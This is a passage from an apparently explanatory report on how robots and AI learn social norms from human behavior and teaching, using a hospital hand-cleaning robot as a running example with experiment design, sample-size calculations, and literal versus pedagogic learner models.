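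The researchers also asked dictators in three of the groups what they expected an AI trained by other dictators to choose. Those who expected selfish choices were more selfish themselves, but the link was clear only among people whose own data had a substantial influence. The analysis was exploratory and can't show whether a low opinion of others made people selfish or selfish people assumed that others were like them.

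### How both groups' results can hold

Every dictator in Frankfurt knew from the start that an algorithm would learn from their choices, so the experiment had no group of people who weren't training an AI. The researchers compared people who trained an AI for themselves with people who trained it for others too. As in Frankfurt, participants in St. Louis behaved much the same whether they or somebody else would meet the AI.

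The Frankfurt experiments lack a group of dictators who did not train an AI. The closest is the group that supplied 1% of the data. If people with so little influence behave as they would without any AI, then knowing that an AI learns from them alone reduces people's selfish choices by about 14 points, a change in the same direction as in St. Louis. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by adding a group with no AI.

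The two games also differed in how much teaching fairness cost the participant. In the original ultimatum experiments, rejecting a low offer taught the AI to be more generous to people in the participant's own position. In the dictator game, teaching the AI to share cost the dictator money twice, once when they shared and again when the AI copied them, and the amounts were in euros instead of cents. People may be more willing to teach generosity when someone else will be paying for it. The 2025 experiments suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because participants rejected unfair offers even though doing so taught the AI to turn down their own future proposals.

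The most useful lesson for the hospital is that pivotality may affect how nurses behave. A nurse who believes the robot learns only from her may act differently from one who believes it also learns from several hundred colleagues. A pilot with a handful of nurses could therefore give the wrong idea of how staff will behave once the whole hospital is training the robot.

### A test for the ward

None of these effect sizes carries over to hand-cleaning, so the hospital needs a test of its own. It should vary the presence of an observer and the notice about the robot separately, which requires four groups:

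| | No observer in the room | Observer in the room |
|---|---|---|
| **No notice about the robot** | Ordinary behavior | Effect of being watched |
| **Notice that the robot is learning** | Effect of the notice | Both together |

Sensors at the doors, beds and dispensers record hand-cleaning in all four groups. The hospital should tell everyone about the sensors beforehand, in the same words, and explain that it uses them for restocking. Otherwise the notice would reveal the recording as well as the robot and repeat the problem with the webcam. The hospital can keep its statements true by training the robot only on data from staff who received the notice.

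The effect of the notice is the difference between the two groups without an observer. The groups with an observer are less informative, because watched staff already clean their hands 90% of the time before touching a patient, which leaves little room for a rise. They are still worth including because they let us compare the effect of the notice with the familiar effect of being watched.

The notice should accurately describe how the robot will be trained, including how many other people it will learn from. It shouldn't ask staff to teach the robot, since asking them to teach is a separate observation regime. If the hospital is considering asking them, it should test that with a separate group.

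A computer should assign people to the four groups at random, because if the hospital asked for volunteers, the keenest hand-washers might all end up in the same group. Even with random assignment, some people who weren't supposed to know about the robot will hear about it from colleagues. The hospital can ask at the end who had heard about it, or it can assign whole wards instead of individuals. Assigning wards limits this problem but requires many wards, since two per group would reveal little no matter how many hand-cleanings the sensors counted. Moving the same staff from one condition to another would require fewer people, but the lasting changes in St. Louis suggest that the effects of one condition could carry over into the next.

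After the main test, the hospital should tell the notified staff that the robot has stopped learning, withdraw the observers, and record all four groups again some days later. If the notified staff return to the same rate as staff who were never notified, the change was temporary. Otherwise, the notice has changed what people on the ward normally do.

Some people may avoid an AI that they know is learning from them. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon et al., 2024), which studies contributors to the photography site Unsplash, points out that people whose work trains an AI can restrict access to that work or stop producing it. Nurses could similarly swap shifts or keep out of rooms where the robot is working. The hospital should count how many do so in each group, because the staff who remain may not be typical.

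### How many observations the test needs

Unwatched staff clean their hands 60% of the time before touching a patient. Suppose the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% among staff who receive the notice. The usual formula for the number of observations in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two rates, p₁ and p₂, are 0.60 and 0.70. Using z₀.₉₇₅ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using z₀.₈₀ = 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the denominator is 0.01. The test therefore needs 354 observations per group, or 1,416 for all four.

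This assumes that every observation comes from a different person. If the sensors record each nurse several times, each observation is less informative, because a careful nurse is careful most of the time. The correction is to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ measures how similar one person's observations are. The spread among the baseline dictators in Frankfurt implies a ρ of about 0.1. With 10 observations per nurse, the multiplier is then 1.9, so each group needs 673 observations from 68 nurses. With 30 observations per nurse, each group still needs 47 nurses. Recording each nurse for longer is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting more nurses, and the hospital will almost certainly have to include several wards.

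In situation B, which better distinguishes the two norms, the rate starts at 10%, and detecting a rise to 20% takes 197 observations per group before the same correction. A test large enough for situation A is therefore also large enough for situation B, provided the sensors record enough staff walking through.

These calculations assume that every nurse reads the notice. Suppose that it raises hand-cleaning by 10 points among nurses who read it but that only 40% do. The average for the whole group would rise by only 4 points, from 60% to 64%, and the hospital would need about 2,300 observations per group instead of 354. Leaving out the nurses who didn't read the notice could bias the result, because those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with. It is better to have someone read the notice aloud to each nurse and check that they understood. But a hospital that plans only to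 put up a poster should test the poster, since it needs to know how staff behave when most of them haven't read it.

If the test finds no difference, the hospital should check the confidence interval before concluding that the notice is harmless. With 354 independent observations in each group and a rate of 60% in both, the interval runs from about -7 to +7 percentage points, which rules out a rise of 10 points but not one of 5.

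## Recognize what people change when they teach

If a notice tells nurses only that a robot is learning, each nurse decides whether to teach it. The hospital could instead ask nurses to show the robot how hand-cleaning works on the ward. Their behavior would then change in ways a researcher can partly predict, because people who teach by example try to choose examples that rule out misunderstandings.

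Ho and colleagues, who contrasted doing a task with showing it, give the example of someone teaching what an even number is. 2, 2 and 2 are all even, and so are 2, 18 and 202. A person drawing even numbers at random from a finite list is equally likely to draw either sequence. But a learner who sees 2, 2 and 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A good example has to fit the right idea and fit badly with the wrong ideas the learner might otherwise adopt.

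### How to model a teacher

Ho and colleagues' model starts with a person who is only doing the task. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each action, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sequence. The model then adds an observer, who applies ordinary IRL to the sequence and so assumes that the person is only doing the task. Finally, it adds a teacher, who knows the true reward function and can work out what the observer would conclude from any sequence. The teacher favors sequences that would leave the observer most confident in the true reward function.

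The same model works for norms. If N is the true norm and d is a demonstration, the probability that the teacher chooses d is:

$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid N) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(N \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'} P_{\text{obs}}(N \mid d')^{\alpha}}$$

P_obs(N | d) is the observer's belief in the true norm after seeing d, and the sum runs over all the demonstrations the teacher could give. The parameter α measures how consistently the teacher picks the demonstration that makes this belief strongest. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random. At α = 1 the teacher picks each demonstration with probability proportional to P_obs(N | d), and at very large α the teacher almost always picks the best one.

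On the ward, a nurse wants to teach the robot Norm 1, under which nobody has to clean their hands in passing. The robot starts by treating Norm 1 and Norm 2 as equally likely. Under Norm 1, it expects staff to clean their hands at the unwatched rates, 60% before touching a patient and 10% in passing. Suppose under Norm 2 they would do so 60% of the time in both situations.

| Demonstration | Probability under Norm 1 | Probability under Norm 2 | Observer's belief in Norm 1 afterwards |
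|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hands before touching a patient, and stop there | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Clean hands before touching a patient, then walk through a room without cleaning them | 54% | 24% | 69% |
| Clean hands before touching a patient, then clean them again in passing | 6% | 36% | 14% |

The nurse can help the robot choose between the norms by walking past the sink, since 90% of staff would do so under Norm 1 and only 40% under Norm 2. Cleaning her hands before touching a patient can't help, however thoroughly she does it. If she is choosing between stopping after the patient and going on to walk past the sink, the formula with α = 1 gives the walk a probability of 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.50), or 58%. With α = 5, the probability is 84%.

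The most useful part of her lesson is therefore something she doesn't do. In a supplement to their paper, Ho and colleagues prove a similar result for a small grid with two goals. Two equally short routes lead to the first goal, but a person heading for the second would be more likely to stray onto one of them than the other. A teacher showing the first goal will favor the route that such a person would be less likely to take.

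### What people change when they show

Ho and colleagues tested the model with two games. In the first, 59 people recruited online moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route pointed to the goal more clearly than the others, because fewer of its moves would also have suited someone heading to a different goal. People whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

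People who were showing zigzagged toward the third goal more often (0.83 trials against 0.26), although the model predicted no difference. They may have done this to make it obvious that they were heading straight for it. So people may use signals that a researcher's model doesn't include.

The second game, with 58 participants, is closer to learning a norm because the observer had to apply what they learned in a new place. White tiles were safe, a yellow tile ended the round and earned points, and each of three other colors was either safe or lost the player two points. All participants knew which colors were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

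People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing wandered across several safe colors, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and went back and forth between them:

| Behavior | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy, which is 0 for a single color) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
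| Number of returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The loops are the most striking difference. A person might step on the same orange tile three times to show that orange is safe, but would have no reason to do so if they only wanted to reach the yellow tile.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Ho and colleagues pointed out that these detours didn't lower participants' scores, since a long route over safe tiles earned as much as a short one. The two groups won about the same number of points. A nurse who makes an extra trip through a patient's room loses time, so she might teach less elaborately. Another reviewer asked whether people who were showing were just acting more randomly. In the published version, the teaching model fit their behavior better than a model of doing with extra randomness.

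How consistently people choose the best lesson is less certain. The researchers fitted α separately for each of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors. In the showing group, α was 1 for five combinations and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. On the ward, that range would put the probability of the nurse's choice anywhere from 58% to more than 99%.

Ho and colleagues also gave both groups' routes to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, even though it treats all behavior as doing. The hospital therefore needn't regard teaching as contamination. If it wants the robot to learn a rule, a few good lessons may help more than many ordinary observations.

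### Teaching while getting the job done

The 2016 formula accounts only for what the observer will learn, but a nurse on a shift also has patients to see. If she followed the formula literally, she would walk through room after room, because each pass without cleaning makes the robot more confident. She would stop only when she reached the limit that the researchers set on the length of a demonstration.

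Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, let demonstrators pursue both aims at once. Their demonstrator plans how each action will affect the world and how it will affect the observer's beliefs. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simple version of this idea, which they take from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They replace the ordinary reward r for each action with:

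$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big[b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}\big]$$

Here b is the observer's belief in the truth before and after the action, and κ is how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. When κ = 0, the demonstrator only does the task.

Suppose the nurse has κ = 1 and counts the time and effort of each walk through a room as a loss of 0.1. Her first pass without cleaning raises the robot's belief in Norm 1 from 50% to 69%, a gain of 0.19. The second raises it to 84%, a gain of 0.14, and the third would raise it to 92%, a gain of 0.08. She therefore makes two passes and goes back to work, because the third would gain less than 0.1. With κ = 2, she would make three. This trade-off between gain and effort explains why people repeat themselves when they teach and why they eventually stop.

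*Communication in Action* includes an experiment in which people had to give up points to teach. Eighty people crossed grids where they lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could throw a player two steps forward instead of one, and did so three-quarters of the time in some rounds and a quarter of the time in others. The 41 people in the showing group had to convey to a partner which kind of round it was, and they won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner got it right.

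Demonstrators made 0.71 more jumps per round than people who were just doing the task, and the odds that a given jump was risky, meaning it could land on a red tile, were about 2.7 times as high. An observer who only counted how often jumps succeeded would learn just as well from safe jumps. Risky jumps teach more only if the observer reasons that nobody would try to leap over a red tile without expecting to clear it. Ho and colleagues conclude that demonstrators relied on observers to think about their intentions.

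This also gives a better measure of how much showing helps. An observer model that treated every move as doing assigned the right answer 8 percentage points more probability when given the showing group's moves. Among 320 human observers, showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. In the tile game, where observers had to judge whether each color was safe, it raised the odds by about half.

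On the ward, the equivalent of a risky jump is walking past the sink while the infection-control team is watching. A nurse is unlikely to do that unless she is sure the rule allows it, so it is a particularly convincing lesson, but many nurses would rather not give it.

### People who don't teach as the model predicts

Asking people to teach doesn't guarantee that they will change their behavior. When Milli and Dragan reanalyzed the tile game, the teaching model fit only 70% of the people in the showing group better than the doing model did. In the other group, the doing model was the better fit for 89.7%. If the ward is similar, about three in ten nurses who agree to teach will just do their jobs as usual while the robot watches. Labeling their behavior as teaching because the hospital asked them to teach may therefore be wrong.

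In some tasks, most people teach by doing the task well. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers with learners in a game where collecting some colored shapes earned a point and collecting others lost one. Teachers who used demonstrations replayed a round while the learner watched. In the experiment where the researchers analyzed these demonstrations, 75% achieved the highest possible score. This is consistent with the tile game, because collecting the good shapes already showed learners which ones were good. A researcher who searched those recordings for loops and detours would have missed most of the teaching.

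The same work also suggests when a hospital should ask for an explanation instead. Sumers and colleagues compared demonstrations with typed messages in 208 pairs. Messages taught the rule better, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on too simple a rule. For example, after watching a teacher collect mostly triangles, a learner might decide that all triangles are good and everything else is bad. If the ward had an exception to Norm 1 for patients in isolation, a robot could miss it because few demonstrations would involve it.

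But messages lost their advantage when the researchers hid the shapes and colors from the teachers, who could then see which objects were good but not what they had in common. Nurses may be in a similar position with rules they follow but can't state. Demonstrations are most useful for those rules, while the hospital can ask nurses to state the others.

### When a lesson teaches the wrong rule

When a teacher adds something for clarity, a learner can mistake it for part of the rule. Developmental psychologists have studied this problem in children. In 2009, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed a theory called natural pedagogy, which says that children treat what an adult deliberately shows them as general knowledge about the world. Under this theory, a child who watches an adult use a cup learns about cups in general if the adult addresses the child first, and otherwise learns only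 about that occasion.

*Communication in Action* describes a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman that fits the theory. Children watched an experimenter tidy up and saw some paperclips stick to a wooden block. Some children saw him drop the block on the paperclips by accident, others saw him place it there on purpose without involving them, and others heard him say "Look, watch this" before he placed it. The children then received similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard those words tried harder than the others to pick up paperclips with the new blocks, and the other two groups didn't detectably differ. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

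Children also pay attention to whether a teacher had a choice. In a 2013 study by Ildikó Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. She either had her hands free or was using both to hold a blanket around herself. When she had first got the infant's attention, more infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free. When she hadn't, whether her hands were free made no clear difference. If a teacher chooses an odd method over an easy one, the odd method looks like what she is trying to teach.

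This is sensible when the teacher is careful, but it also leads learners to treat a careless flourish as an instruction. Children often copy steps that plainly don't help achieve the goal, which psychologists call overimitation. They may also expect others to follow those steps. In 2012, the psychologist Ben Kenward had 48 three- and five-year-olds watch an adult perform tasks that included a needless action. A puppet then left that action out. Most of the children protested, some even after the puppet had achieved the goal, so they can't just have thought the action was necessary for success. They seem to have learned that it was part of how one ought to do the task.

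Children can infer a norm without being deliberately taught it. Butler and three colleagues reported in 2015 that three-year-olds protested when people used a new object differently from the first adult they had seen use it, whether or not that adult had been teaching them. But the children who had been taught kept protesting for longer as one person after another ignored the rule. Teaching may therefore make a mistaken norm harder to correct.

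Children learn differently from robots, so nobody can use these studies to predict how often a robot will make such mistakes. But robots can make them for the same reason children do, which is that nothing in a demonstration marks which parts the rule requires and which parts the teacher added. If a nurse lathers her hands for a full minute so that the robot can't miss it, the robot may conclude that a minute is normal and bring supplies late, or treat her colleagues' ordinary cleaning as a violation. If she walks through a second room after every patient to show that she needn't clean her hands there, a robot that copies sequences may learn the detour too.

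The worst mistake on the ward, shown in the last row of the table, is for a nurse to clean her hands in passing to set a good example. Cleaning in passing is six times as likely under Norm 2 as under Norm 1, while walking past the sink is only 2.25 times as likely under Norm 1 as under Norm 2. One needless cleaning therefore outweighs two correct demonstrations. A conscientious nurse who knows that everyone is watching her lesson may well make this mistake, because walking past the sink can look careless.

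### Signs that someone is teaching

If lessons always looked inefficient, the robot could pick them out by itself. *Communicating through Acting*, by Gong, Jiang and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment on how people recognize communication. Thirty students watched one-second videos of an actress making the same movement, such as twisting a puzzle cube, with the object in her hand, with it lying untouched on the table within her reach, or with no object in sight. They rated how communicative each video was on a seven-point scale.

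The average score was 4.23 when she held the object, 5.29 when it lay nearby and 3.87 when it was missing. The videos without an object scored lowest even though their movements achieved nothing, so inefficiency alone doesn't suggest communication. Viewers often couldn't tell what those movements were for. An action seems most like a message when people can recognize its practical purpose and see that it isn't achieving it. A nurse who rubs her hands together next to a dispenser without pressing it would probably come across as teaching.

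Her best lesson for Norm 1 has no such sign. When unwatched staff treat a patient and then pass through another room, they clean their hands for the patient and skip the sink while passing through 54% of the time (60% × 90%). A nurse who does this to teach moves the same way as one who is just working, so the hospital should have nurses mark the beginning and end of each lesson, such as by pressing a button on the robot. How much the robot should infer from the lesson is a separate decision.

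### Teaching a learner one can't see into

Nurses also have to guess what the robot already knows. Suppose a nurse thinks it doesn't know whether hand-cleaning matters at all, and that without any rule staff would clean their hands only 10% of the time before touching a patient. She would expect cleaning her hands before touching a patient to raise the robot's belief in Norm 1 from 50% to 86%. She would expect walking past the sink to teach it nothing, since 90% of staff would do that with or without Norm 1. Her careful teaching would leave the robot exactly as unsure between Norm 1 and Norm 2 as it was before.

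People often misjudge what a robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies the robot wasn't learning at all, but scripted movements and a well-timed gaze made it look as if it was. People still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. On the ward, a robot that turns its head toward a nurse could prompt the same changes even when nobody has asked her to teach. The hospital should record how the robot behaved around her as well as what it told her.

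Dallas and colleagues also found that when a robot learns only after a teaching session is over, teachers tend to give it less varied demonstrations because they can't see what it has misunderstood. If the ward robot said after each lesson whether it now expected to clean its hands in passing, nurses would know what to show it next. But they would also see how their behavior was changing the robot, which would help anyone who wanted to influence it for other reasons.

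Training the teachers can help a great deal. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave beginners guidance based on a computer's calculation of which demonstrations would be most instructive. With only eight demonstrations per skill, the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill people had practiced teaching and by 70% on skills they hadn't. The experimenters knew what good performance looked like for these motor skills, whereas the hospital is trying to find out from the teachers what good performance looks like for a norm.

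Guidance can therefore go too far. If the hospital tells nurses to walk past the sink without cleaning their hands, their demonstrations will only repeat what the hospital already believes. It could instead tell them that the robot hasn't learned whether it must clean its hands when passing through a room, and let them decide what to show it. The hospital could check whether even this guidance changes the lessons by borrowing a design from *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), in which people teach a robot a task, receive guidance from it, and then teach the task again. If nurses clean their hands in passing during the first round and walk past the sink in the second, the hospital should ask them why before training the robot on either round.

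## Choose how the AI should read a possible lesson

When a nurse cleans her hands in front of the robot, she may be doing her job or trying to show the robot something. A literal learner assumes that people are always just doing the task. A pedagogic learner, which many researchers call "pragmatic" (a term from the study of what speakers imply), assumes that the demonstrator chose the behavior in order to teach. Either learner can meet a nurse who is just working or one who is teaching, so there are four combinations, and the robot misinterprets her behavior in two of them.

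### The four combinations on the ward

The nurse's robot from earlier was a literal learner that started from even odds. If she cleaned her hands for a patient and then walked past the sink in another room, it gave Norm 1, the true norm, a probability of 69%. If she stopped after the patient, the probability was 50%.

A pedagogic learner works out how likely a teacher of each norm would be to choose what it saw, using the formula for showing, and then applies Bayes' rule:

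$$P_{\text{ped}}(N \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{show}}(d \mid N)\,P(N)}{\sum_{N'} P_{\text{show}}(d \mid N')\,P(N')}$$

Suppose that α = 5 and that the robot thinks the nurse was choosing between ending her demonstration after the patient and going on to walk past the sink. A nurse teaching Norm 1 would choose the walk 84% of the time. A nurse teaching Norm 2 would choose it only 8% of the time, because the walk would point the robot toward the wrong norm.

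| What the robot sees | Literal learner's belief in Norm 1 | Pedagogic learner's belief in Norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She cleans her hands for a patient, then walks past the sink in another room | 69% | 91% |
| She cleans her hands for a patient and goes no further | 50% | 15% |

In the second case, the pedagogic learner assigns 85% probability to Norm 2, which is false, although the two norms don't differ on anything the nurse did. The learner assumes that a teacher of Norm 1 would have gone on to walk past the sink, so it counts the missing walk as evidence for Norm 2. This is reasonable if the nurse was teaching, but if she just had no reason to go into another room, the missing walk isn't evidence for either norm.

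How often this happens depends on the nurse. One who is teaching Norm 1 walks past the sink 84% of the time. Compare her with a nurse who is only working, and who passes through another room after two of her ten patients, skipping the sink both times. On average, the learners give the true norm these probabilities per patient:

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is doing | 54% | 30% |
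| Nurse is showing | 66% | 79% |

The robot loses 24 points when it mistakes work for teaching and 13 when it mistakes teaching for work. More data makes the first mistake much worse. A pedagogic learner that treats the working nurse's ten patients as ten separate lessons reaches odds of about 9,000 to 1 in favor of Norm 2. A literal learner that sees the same ten patients gives Norm 1 a probability of 84%.

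These figures depend on how often the nurse's work takes her past a sink. If it did so after more than about six in ten patients, the pedagogic learner would do better than the literal one even though the nurse wasn't teaching, because its exaggerated reading would happen to favor the true norm.

The results also depend on two choices by the programmer, one of which is the value of α. Values from 1 to 20 fitted people's teaching demonstrations in the 2016 tile game, and over that range the pedagogic learner's belief in Norm 2 after a missing walk varies from 60% to 99.9%.

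The programmer also has to choose which demonstrations to list as ones the nurse could have given. Suppose the programmer adds one in which she cleans her hands again in passing. A nurse teaching Norm 2 would choose it 93% of the time because it teaches that norm so well. She would stop after the patient only 6% of the time, compared with 16% for a nurse teaching Norm 1. Stopping therefore now counts for Norm 1 instead of against it, and raises the probability of Norm 1 to 72%. This happens to be the right direction, but the robot would reach the same 72% on a ward where Norm 2 was true.

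### Why the literal reading is the safer mistake

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds far beyond any one ward. They treat learning from a person as a common-payoff game, in which the person and the robot always receive the same payoff. The payoff could be the accuracy of the robot's conclusion or how well it later does the job. The literal learner is the best possible response to someone who is doing, and the pedagogic learner is the best possible response to someone who is showing. If U is the payoff, with the learner named first and the person's behavior second, then:

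$$U_{\text{ped, show}} \ge U_{\text{lit, show}} \ge U_{\text{lit, do}} \ge U_{\text{ped, do}}$$

The proof takes one step per inequality:

1. The pedagogic learner is the best response to someone who is showing, so no other learner does better with her.
2. Someone who is showing has adapted her behavior to a literal learner, so she does at least as well with it as someone who is just doing the task.
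3. The literal learner is the best response to someone who is doing, so a pedagogic learner can't do better with her.

So a literal learner with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic learner with a worker. This holds even if the person's behavior isn't optimal, because the second step requires only that showing is no worse than doing. The four ward figures fall in the same order (79%, 66%, 54%, 30%). The exception for busier routes doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ward figures cover only the case where Norm 1 is true, while the theorem's payoff is averaged over everything the person might be teaching.

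The second step can fail in practice. When a nurse cleans her hands in passing to set a good example, a literal learner puts only 14% on Norm 1, so it would have learned more from her ordinary work. The theorem also doesn't cover people whose interests differ from the robot's.

Milli and Dragan then tested the learners on the recordings of real people playing the tile game. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were doing than the literal learner did with people who were showing. The pedagogic learner should have had the advantage with people who were showing, because its assumption about them was supposedly correct, but it gained nothing from that assumption. The literal learner did slightly better with them, though the difference could easily have been chance.

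Simulated teachers who followed the model exactly did give the pedagogic learner its expected advantage, so the problem was how real people differ from the model. Three in ten people who were asked to show the task behaved more like people just doing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so the mix doesn't fully explain the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and those too reduced the literal learner's accuracy less.

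Milli and Dragan tried the obvious fix, a more accurate model of how people teach. Their model let each action be partly doing and partly showing. It predicted people's moves far better, but a learner that used it was no better at working out which colors were safe.

They show how this can happen with a small example that has two hypotheses and three possible actions. Two of the actions reveal the hypothesis, and the third is ambiguous. In their data, the ambiguous action occurs once under the first hypothesis and twice under the second. One model predicts the frequencies of the revealing actions well but treats the ambiguous action as equally likely under both hypotheses. Another gets the revealing actions wrong but has the two-to-one ratio right. The first model makes the observed actions four times as probable overall as the second does. But it assigns a probability of only 12.5% to the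 correct hypotheses in all three ambiguous cases together, while the second assigns 14.8%. The hospital therefore can't choose between learners by checking which one better predicts what nurses do.

### The case for assuming that people teach

The argument for pedagogic learners starts from the fact that people have good reason to teach a machine that will help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The paper shows that the person's best behavior can differ from what an expert working alone would do.

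In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. At the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55.

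Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watched someone steer across a map and then had to find the high-reward areas by itself. It learned more from routes designed to teach than from expert routes. The robot ran ordinary IRL, so it was a literal learner. The simulation is therefore evidence that teaching helps, but it doesn't show whether the robot should assume that it is being taught. The robot was hardest to teach when it expected either random or nearly perfect behavior. When it expected nearly perfect behavior, too many goals would lead to the same route.

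*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) tested a robot that assumes the person is choosing her actions to teach it. In the simulated kitchen, a cook wants soup, but the robot's initial best guess is salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal learner does not infer that she wants soup. A pedagogic learner does, because a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it helps her make the soup. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable cook (β = 5), the pair made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With a very erratic cook (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

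Those cooks were simulated to behave as the pedagogic learner expected. The robot also corrected its belief by interpreting a pause, and the ward robot makes the same kind of inference when it infers Norm 2 from a nurse not passing through a room. A real cook might pause for an unrelated reason, such as a phone ringing.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the most direct reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pedagogic learner responds more strongly to what a person does, which gives her more control over the learner even if its model of her is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. In one possible shape, both blocks go on the side. In the other, one goes on the side and one on top, so a person who wants that shape can start with either placement.

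Suppose she wants both blocks on the side and places hers there. A literal learner doubles the odds of that shape, because someone who wanted the other shape would have made this move only half the time. If it started out 30% sure, it is now only 46% sure, so it puts its own block on top, which ruins the shape. She could not have prevented this with any move. A pedagogic learner notices that someone who wanted the other shape would have started on top to make that clear. It concludes that she wants both blocks on the side and puts its own there.

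This is a weakness of literal learners, and it matters most when the robot must act after a single move. The ward robot can keep watching, and two more walks past a sink would take a literal learner from 69% to 92%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's guarantee also requires that each goal has its own signal, that signaling carries no penalty, and that both partners are close to perfectly rational. The second condition fails when a nurse makes an extra trip for the robot, because she loses time. The reply about control assumes that she is trying to control the robot, but a robot that responds strongly to her signals will respond just as strongly to things she does for other reasons.

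*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) compared pairs of artificial teachers and learners in a simulated block-stacking task with 35 goals. Learning was faster when the teacher was trained to avoid ambiguity and the learner was trained to recognize goals from its own movements than with the standard pair, especially when there were few demonstrations. But after every demonstration, the teacher told the learner whether its guess at the goal was correct. A ward robot that got this kind of feedback wouldn't drift toward Norm 2 for ten patients in a row.

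Experiments with human observers suggest that the pedagogic reading helps a little. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues showed new participants 464 recordings from the tile game, and told only some observers that the player was trying to show them which colors were safe. Being told raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14, enough to take an observer from 75% correct to about 77%. Watching a player who really was trying to show the safe colors helped much more, raising the odds by about half.

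The instruction did no detectable harm when the player had only been doing the task, which supports the pedagogic reading. People may be better than Milli and Dragan's learner at ignoring a bad assumption. In the later experiment with jumper tiles, Ho and colleagues found no benefit from telling observers that the player was communicating. They suggest that with only two possible answers, good demonstrations left little for interpretation to add. Observers who weren't told could also have guessed that someone was teaching them, which would make the pedagogic reading look less useful than it is. In both experiments, though, most of the observers' gains came from the demonstrator's effort.

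### Learners that infer whether someone is teaching

A robot doesn't have to commit itself in advance. It can treat teaching as one more unknown, t, and infer it together with the norm:

$$P(N,t \mid d) \propto P(d \mid N,t)\,P(N)\,P(t)$$

Suppose the ward robot starts with a 50% chance that the nurse is teaching, and knows that ordinary work takes her through another room after about one patient in five. When she stops after a single patient, the robot gives Norm 2 a probability of 64%, compared with 85% for the fully pedagogic learner. After ten patients, it gives Norm 1 a probability of 55%. She went no further after eight of them, which ordinary work explains fairly well, but so does a lesson in Norm 2, so the robot can't rule out either explanation. If it starts with a 10% chance that she is teaching, it gives Norm 1 a probability of 79%, close to the literal learner's 84%. This learner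 avoids the pedagogic learner's disaster, but its answer depends heavily on a starting guess that somebody has to supply.

Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind and gave it their recordings. On average, it assigned a higher probability of teaching to people who were showing than to people who were doing, by about 9 percentage points in the tile game and 17 in the jumper game. Gaps of that size are too small to classify one nurse reliably.

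Other cues could help the robot recognize a lesson. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people see a movement as communicative when it would be an unlikely way to pursue any practical goal, and more so when it is repeated. In one study, participants watched a dot that represented someone walking and rated how communicative its paths were. They rated the paths 4.64 out of 7 in open space but 2.99 when obstacles explained the same paths. To use this cue, the robot has to know enough about nursing to tell whether a nurse who walks through the same room three times is teaching or going back for a blood pressure cuff she forgot.

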